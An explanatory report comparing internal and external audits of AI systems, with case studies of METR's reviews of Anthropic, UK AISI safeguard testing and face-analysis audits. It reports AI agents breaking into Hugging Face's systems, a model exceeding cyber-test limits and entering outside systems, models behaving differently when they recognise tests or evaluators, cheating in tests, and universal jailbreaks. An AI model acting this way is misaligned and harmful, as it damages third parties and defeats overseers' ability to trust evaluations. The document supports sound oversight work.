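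Staff who do find problems may also be unable to publicise them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

Supporters of internal auditing reply that reporting separately to the board protects auditors from the managers they examine, and that companies have selfish reasons to listen to them. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The argument from self-interest seems right for faults that quickly embarrass the company, but it is much weaker for a hiring tool that turns away qualified women, since nobody may ever trace the harm to the vendor. Schuett also concedes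 that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, so he wants external auditors as well.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides what happens afterwards. In their example, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope and handled all public communication about the results.

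Even people with no financial stake can miss a fault because everyone around them makes the same assumptions. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. A company can try to counter this by employing its own sceptics. Anthropic, for example, set up a team to show how its methods for making models behave as intended could fail. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, allows that internal staff can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams they check. Such teams probably help, though they still hear the company's view every day. Outsiders can share the developer's blind spots too, especially if they use the same standard tests.

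Outsiders may also know things that the developer doesn't. AI researchers may not recognise that a model's answer about a virus is dangerous, whereas a biosecurity specialist would. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may lack the data to test for risks in classified fields. But this is an argument for expertise more than for oversight, because a developer could get much the same benefit by employing a biologist. The experts the Forum describes design tests for the developer's internal use and don't judge whether the developer's safety claims are true.

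An auditor who works with several developers can compare them, which an internal auditor can't do. Brundage and colleagues expect such auditors to notice patterns and pass on good practice. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could find out through the Frontier Model Forum which tests other developers run, but they would learn only what those companies chose to share. Comparisons are difficult for external auditors too. According to the Forum, assessors design their studies differently and have no technical standards to make the results comparable. The benefit also depends on which developers take part. If only the more careful ones pay for audits, the riskiest companies go unexamined.

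Even if a vendor's internal team checks its CV tool perfectly, an employer choosing a tool can't distinguish that vendor from a careless vendor that makes identical claims. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful developers will then bear higher costs without any reward. A credible outside audit would let customers, investors and insurers tell careful developers from careless ones without each having to investigate.

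The danger is that people can trust an outside check too much and rely on it even when it is narrow or careless. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

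Finally, the people a system harms may not be its customers. Raji and colleagues argue that internal checks start from the company's legal duties and its own principles, so they tend to reflect the concerns of regulators and buyers. A company that sells software to the police will listen to police officers before it listens to residents of the streets they patrol. The internal procedure from 2020 is meant to address this by including independent experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review. But in such consultations, the company usually still decides whom to ask and how to interpret the answers.

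Outsiders can overlook these people as well. Raji and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, tested companies' face-recognition systems for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. An outside check is more likely to help the people affected if they, or someone acting for them, can influence what it covers.

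### The case for insiders

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its members have an obvious interest in this view, but some of the reasons for it are strong, and independent researchers share them.

Insiders know the context. An internal auditor can sit in on meetings, talk to engineers and learn that the team dropped a test last month because the early results looked bad. An outsider who sees only the final report may not know the test existed. But insiders can get used to things that would alarm a newcomer.

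Insiders also usually have better access. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors could examine only a system's outputs, because companies protected training data and earlier versions of their models as trade secrets. An outsider could measure the CV tool's gap but might be unable to find its cause. This is a strong argument for internal checking under current arrangements, but those arrangements can change. Raji and colleagues later surveyed audits in other fields, from nursing homes to greenhouse-gas reporting, and found that every audit system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Insiders don't always see everything either. Schuett mentions the criticism that risk and compliance staff may, without realising it, see only what the product teams choose to show them.

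Frontier models change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases came about every 110 days. An outside audit usually describes a system at one moment, but an internal team can follow it throughout development. Internal teams can also examine models that only the company's staff use, which outside checks have largely missed. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors monitor systems continuously and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold, but this would require much closer contact with developers than a one-off audit does.

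A thorough internal check takes time too. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's risk assessments for GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, but Schuett thinks a further delay would have been in society's interest. Insiders save the time that outsiders spend negotiating contracts and learning how the company works, but if they save much more than that, they may be checking less.

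Confidentiality is a more serious objection to outside checks for frontier models than for most products. Detailed knowledge of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them, so the Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to receive only the minimum information they need. An internal audit team could also receive reports from worried employees. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell internal audit, which could warn the board without releasing dangerous details.

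Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. Companies can therefore share secrets under strict conditions, though a leaked method for disabling a model's safeguards could do more public harm than a leaked set of accounts. The objection seems to justify using only a few outsiders with good security, but not excluding all outsiders.

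The remaining arguments for leaving the checking to developers are cost and the shortage of qualified people. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments of frontier models. But companies will struggle to staff internal audit too, because few people know both AI and auditing, as Schuett admits. If developers recruit the best evaluators for their own audit teams, they worsen the shortage outside. Internal audit also requires a separate team at each developer, while one outside team can work for several.

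### Finding faults and reporting them

Insiders are often better placed to find faults, but outsiders are often freer to disclose them. DeAngelo's two-part measure of audit quality, from *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), offers a way to weigh these advantages against each other. Writing about financial auditors, she defined quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach" (quoted in Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, *Measuring Audit Quality*).

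Multiplying the two chances works for faults in AI systems too. The numbers below are invented, and "reporting" means telling people outside the company.

| Checker | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of reporting it, once found | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Outsider with good access | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Outsider with poor access | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

If a system had 100 serious faults, the insider would find 90 but report only 27. The outsider would report 80% of the faults they found. With good access, they would find 50 and report 40. With poor access, they would find 30 and report 24, fewer than the insider. In this example, outside checking gets more faults reported only if the outsider can find at least 34 of the 100.

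If the insider reported 45% of the faults it found instead of 30%, its score would also rise, to about 0.41, slightly higher than that of the outsider with good access. Better protection for staff who speak up could therefore achieve as much as opening the company to outsiders, if it led them to report more of the faults they found.

Using both checkers gets more faults reported than using either alone. The insider fails to report 73% of the faults, and the outsider with good access fails to report 60%. If their checks are independent, meaning that one checker's success with a fault doesn't affect the other's chances, both fail for 0.73 × 0.60, or about 44%, of the faults. The public would then hear about the other 56%, compared with 27% from the insider alone or 40% from the outsider alone.

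The checks stop being independent when the external reviewer relies on the internal reviewer's evidence. The two then tend to find the same faults, so together they find fewer distinct ones. If the external reviewer finds 40 faults, including all 27 that the internal reviewer found, the combined total is still only 40.

The result is worse if the developer selects the evidence. Suppose the outsider does no testing and works only from a file the developer has prepared. The developer's staff know about 90 faults, but the file covers only the 27 that the developer is willing to disclose. However honest and skilled the outsider is, it can't report any others. The public still learns about only 27 faults, but the developer can now say that an independent organisation has checked its work.

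If the file covered all 90 faults, the outsider might still find 50 of them and report 40. Some of those 40 would be faults that the insider had found but not reported, so the total reported could reach about 55, almost as high as with independent checks. Both checkers would miss the ten faults that the insider never found. In this example, most of the harm comes from letting the company choose what to hand over. Relying on the insider's evidence does little harm if that evidence is complete.

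Raji and colleagues describe a study of audits in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations. The study's author blamed this partly on managers who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outsiders who confirm a developer's work and outsiders who use their own methods. To confirm the work, an outsider might rerun the developer's tests or review its reasoning. This can reveal scoring errors or conclusions that go beyond the data. An outsider with its own methods is more likely to find faults that the developer's tests could never reveal, so its check is closer to being independent of the developer's.

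The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models that are far from dangerous levels of capability. But the developer's own tests may be the main evidence that a model is far from those levels. Poor tests can make a model look safe enough for confirmation alone, even when an independent method is most needed.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, note that there is little agreement on how to define audit quality. Unlike DeAngelo, some researchers define it by how much assurance an audit gives that the company's financial reports are good. DeAngelo's formula counts a trivial fault the same as a disastrous one and ignores false alarms. It also leaves out faults that the insider finds and the company quietly fixes before launch, although this may protect people better than an outsider's report six months later. If "reporting" meant telling the board,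 the insider's chance of reporting might rise from 0.3 to 0.7, which would raise its score to 0.63, the highest in the table, but the public would then depend on the board to act.

Having two checkers can also change how likely each is to catch a problem. Brundage and colleagues think that developers who expect an outside review may invest in better safeguards earlier. But critics of the three lines model fear that each checker might make less effort because it assumes the other will catch any problems.

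The balance will also differ between systems. An outsider can find the CV tool's six-point gap by submitting invented applications, without seeing any of the vendor's files, so an insider has little advantage in detecting it. If only the developer's staff can use a frontier model, an outsider may find nothing. Unless the developer gives outsiders access, the public will hear about a fault only if an insider reports it.

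## What have outside reviews of AI systems found, and did anything change?

Outsiders have tested commercial face-analysis software, audited algorithms in Dutch government offices and reviewed frontier developers' safety claims. They usually found something that the people in charge had missed or described too favourably. It is harder to show that these reviews made systems safer, partly because developers often have several reasons to fix a fault.

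### Face-analysis software: naming the makers

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They needed no help from the companies because any customer could submit pictures. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results with the companies' names.

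In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, to see whether the companies it had publicly named now did better than the others.

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
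|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

The companies named in the first audit improved most for darker-skinned women, the group on which they had done worst. Their error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for that group, but by only 6 to 8 points overall. Amazon's program misclassified nearly one in three darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

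The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from even higher error rates. IBM's new error rate was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. And a program could do well on formal portraits but still fail on blurry security footage. Still, the named companies' error rates fell so much on identical photographs that they had probably worked on this particular fault, and the audit is the most likely reason all three did so at the same time.

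### Dutch government algorithms: how well public bodies check themselves

A public body has no sales to protect, so it might check its algorithms more honestly than a vendor would. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch state and has a legal right to see its records, looked into this in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It compared each algorithm with a list of basic requirements on responsibility, data, privacy and security.

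Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one requirement. The police, for example, did not check for bias in the algorithm they used to forecast where and when crimes were likely. The national identity-data office could not establish for itself whether its outsourced software correctly judged the quality of passport photographs. Both were failures of internal assurance, because the body responsible for the algorithm did not know how well it worked.

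The Court's later survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), covered far more systems in much less depth. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems, some of them still experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. These figures are self-reported, so the actual situation may be worse.

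The Court reports to parliament but cannot order an agency to fix an algorithm or stop using it. The survey did not re-examine the original nine, so it cannot show whether the six that failed improved. It does suggest that two years after a critical audit, many other public bodies had still not done the basic checks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of them, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In each review, METR asks whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion.

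METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, dealt with the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public, and a draft of its own staff's critique. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it doubted some of the evidence:

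- The model might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it, in which case its good behaviour would say little about how it behaves elsewhere.
- METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, so there might be more. In METR's own tests, for instance, this model had cheated more often than the previous one.
- The main evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

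Five of the 16 employees at first said that the model could probably do this within three months or could do it already. METR's March review recorded that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them again. In its second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The March account was therefore wrong, and so was Anthropic's claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

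The survey also had a more basic flaw. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

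Both reviews affected what Anthropic wrote. After seeing a draft of the March review, the company revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published the second review in two versions, one as first written and one allowing for the corrections it expected. It recommended the first, which lets readers see what the reviewers objected to before the company responded. METR had also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of its coding assistant for misbehaviour by the model, up from about 10%.

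By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That puts it near the bottom of any scale of assurance levels.

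The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and thought that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would suppose. This is much less reassuring than a plain "low", because a rating that depends on the models' limited abilities may stop being true when the next model arrives.

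Anthropic had the right to veto all three of these 2026 reviews. It blocked none of them, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor point in March. That month, METR wrote that it wanted to end such vetoes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators much the same access as the company's own risk teams, with a right to publish their findings. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company then gave METR researchers employee-level access in October. METR published its October review a few days later, so that publication can't have caused the change. The earlier reviews may have helped, by showing that METR could handle secrets and criticise the company without badly damaging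 it.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

METR's next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used far more evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR published the assessment in November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

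METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. When METR included other companies' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

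Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to give its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is better than silent redaction, because readers know where the gaps are. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

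METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about this risk in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's report, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted the report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

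On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's report may well have led Anthropic to amend the filing sooner. But the company had already said it was close to the threshold, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to keep its warnings to investors up to date.

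The effect on public knowledge is easier to see. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's main estimate to a national audience the day the estimate came out.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards

Testers who attack a model's safeguards can show the developer failures it can reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it tested. These methods get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. However, they had become harder to find. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

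OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it gave testers at the UK AI Security Institute unfinished versions of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. OpenAI says some of these led it to change its software, and others led it to retrain its automatic filters or enforce its rules differently.

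This is fairly direct evidence that outside testing changed a system, though it comes from the company that made the changes. It does not show how much the institute contributed to the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, because developers also run such attacks themselves and hire others to do so.

### Incidents during tests

In 2026, several tests of AI systems' hacking skills affected real people and companies. The UK institute ran one of them as an outside tester. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left its test environment connected to the internet, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected outsiders. The institute published a report in August. The clearest change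 was that the institute stopped making internet access standard in its cyber tests.

The institute and Anthropic later published separate investigations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario, but their output more often mentioned that someone was testing them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models may only be better at recognising a test, not safer. The outside analysis was useful even though it didn't settle the question, because Anthropic's account alone would have left readers with one explanation.

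Preparing for an outside review can also uncover faults. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering records for METR in August found a set that the first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records, found no others as serious, and notified everyone affected. METR gets some credit for this, because Anthropic's staff might not have gone back to those records without an outside request.

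In a larger incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood, the AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also published its own report, which allows a rare comparison between internal and external accounts of the same event.

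The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's and METR's reports on the attack in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. METR's report explained far more about the agents. Hundreds of them had set aside their separate tasks and organised themselves to carry out the attack, and METR described their apparent reasons. OpenAI's report also set out planned improvements to training, supervision and incident response. Because OpenAI published these plans with its own findings, METR's inquiry mainly changed what the public knew.

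The agents had produced more than 70,000 messages and files, so the three investigators needed a lot of help from AI to analyse them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

An inquiry on this scale depended on free computing from OpenAI, the company under investigation, which could have refused to provide it. Free computing isn't a fee, though, and METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI. METR also used a model related to the agents it was investigating, which might share their habits and so miss them or describe them too kindly. There is no sign that either problem distorted METR's report, but readers would not have to take that on trust if investigators could pay for their own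 computing and check the results with another company's model.

### What the cases can prove

Most of these reviews were voluntary, but the Dutch agencies could not refuse the Court of Audit, and employers in New York City need an audit before they use a hiring tool. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside their companies. Developers that volunteer may be unusually careful, or may agree only when they expect a tolerable result, so their reviews provide little evidence about the rest of the industry.

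The published reviews may also be a favourable selection. While Anthropic held a veto, it could in principle have blocked the publication of a damaging review. The agreement made this harder by leaving METR free to tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have had reason to ask why if none had followed.

Models may also behave better for some people than for others. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they make a clean test result slightly weaker evidence of how a model behaves with everyone else.

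No one knows what would have happened without each review, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Only the face-analysis study had a comparison group, and it had no starting measurement for those companies. An auditor could do better by privately testing ten similar products, publicly naming five chosen at random, and testing all ten again a year later. The auditor would have to keep quiet about the other five for that year, which is hard to justify if the faults are dangerous.

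With those limits in mind, the changes that followed each check look like this:

| Outside check | What changed afterwards | Did the check cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis audits | The products, which made fewer errors on darker-skinned women | Probably |
| UK institute's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards | The safeguards | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The institute's own testing practice | Probably, because of the incident |
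| METR's request for Anthropic's test records | Anthropic found another incident and notified those affected | Very likely |
| METR's first two reviews of 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, with further corrections expected | Yes |
| METR's November assessment | Public knowledge, and perhaps Anthropic's statement about its threshold | Yes for the first, uncertain for the second |
| METR's October review and its Hugging Face inquiry | Public knowledge | Yes |
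| Dutch audit and survey | Public knowledge; repairs to the algorithms are uncertain | Yes for the first |

Companies changed their products and safeguards when an outside reviewer reported a specific failure that they could reproduce, such as a wrong answer about a photograph or a way past a filter. Anthropic mostly responded to METR's criticisms of its arguments by improving the arguments. This helps people outside the company who rely on the reports, but correcting how a survey of 16 employees is described does not make the model safer.

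A finding that has only informed the public so far can still be useful. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ released better versions of their systems after Buolamwini and Gebru measured the fault and named the companies. Some of the 2026 reviews are only weeks old, and any effects on the systems may take longer to appear.

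## What must outsiders be allowed to see?

The outside reviews described so far relied on very different kinds of access, from submitting photographs as ordinary customers, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, to reading unpublished reports, as METR did. How much outsiders need to see depends on the claim they are checking.

### Access to the system itself

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a system and study the outputs, but can't look inside. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the outsider can see the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes for each input, and can also fine-tune it (train it further).

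*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because this gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box access is good for showing that a fault exists. For example, a tester can show that a model is able to write working attack code by getting it to do so, without seeing its weights.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box access is much worse for proving that a fault is absent than for proving that one exists. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss failures that only strange inputs trigger. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

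In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor defends auditing a system without seeing its internal workings. She says she doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people. She thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the cause to engineers. An auditor who also fixed the faults would have a conflict of interest.

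This seems right for the CV-screening tool, where past decisions would show the six-point gap. But the vendor or employer has to hand over those records, so she is asking for more than the right to send queries. The argument works badly for an unreleased frontier model, which has no record of use and might do its worst damage only once.

Grey-box access helps an outsider measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model refuses the same dangerous request 1,000 times. A black-box tester knows only that the dangerous answer is uncommon. A grey-box tester who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate whether a particular dangerous answer would appear once in 5,000 attempts or once in a billion, which matters if millions of people use the model. But the probabilities won't reveal an ability that safety training has merely suppressed.

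Testers with white-box access can fine-tune a model to see whether an ability that seems to have been removed comes back. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. White-box testers can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of relying on trial and error.

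White-box auditors can sometimes also find evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers it gives conservatives with those it gives liberals, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal values differ at all between the two groups. If they don't, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. These methods are still imperfect, and nobody knows how to analyse a large model completely, so even full access doesn't support a guarantee.

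### Documents, logs, staff and time

None of this shows an outsider how the company built the system or how it makes decisions. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to that kind of information, which includes training data, source code and internal test results. Such access can help an auditor trace a fault to its source. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

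Documents can establish what a company's policy is, but not whether anyone follows it. Logs are better evidence of that. A record of who approved a release, and when, can confirm that the company applied its own rules on that occasion. But an auditor who sees only a sample can't tell whether the company did so at other times, and someone may have left entries out. Staff can explain how decisions really get made and what pressure people were under when they wrote a document. Their accounts are weak evidence of how the model behaves, though, and people forget things or protect their colleagues.

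Outside evaluators also need enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with under a week has little chance to design new tests or rerun one that gave an odd result.

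The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a model with a significant jump in ability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when the jump is even larger or the release depends on the evaluation result. However, the developer may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model properly.

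### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The readiness column gives their estimates from January 2026. The dates for the top three levels assume investment in the necessary methods and tools.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, output probabilities, filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | Achievable; early pilots done |
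| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some internal tests; extensive attacks; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; training data; any process and all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
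| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to sites | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could discover that the company had reported only its most favourable test results, but probably not that it had trained a model in secret.

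AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties expect cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

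They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which included staff interviews and figures for computing power, looks more like AAL-2, but it covered only one question and METR had restricted access to internal systems. So none of the reviews described above fully reaches AAL-2, although the employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October could make such an audit possible.

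### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The system an auditor examines may not be representative of the developer's other systems. Developers run many versions of their models at once, including research models and internal tools that have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines the public chatbot may never learn about a riskier internal tool. Similarly, an auditor could approve the standard CV tool while the vendor's largest customer uses a modified one.

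A company can keep the same model but loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these changes could make the auditor's results wrong for the product people use.

Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent, a program that carries out a long series of steps with outside tools, because no single step looks harmful. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

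A developer might also guard its public service well but store the model's weights on poorly protected servers. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had praised. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

One proposal is to audit the whole company, looking at its models and other software, its computing hardware and its governance together. The audit covers hardware because a developer that can't account for a large amount of computing may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Company-wide audits cost far more than tests of one product, though, and a narrow audit does no harm if its conclusion is equally narrow. It becomes misleading when a company advertises a test of one chatbot as proof that the whole company is safe.

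### A method for ordinary high-risk systems

Most high-risk systems are not frontier models, and an outsider can learn a lot about them by asking the right people. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a method for this at Carnegie Mellon University. Applied to the CV tool, it would go like this:

1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, those who put the tool into use, end-users (the recruiters) and people affected by it (the applicants). A responsibility matrix, which is a grid of these roles against the stages of the tool's life, shows how involved each was at each stage.
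2. The assessor interviews them, concentrating on the stages where each had most responsibility, and collects the data, code, models and documentation.
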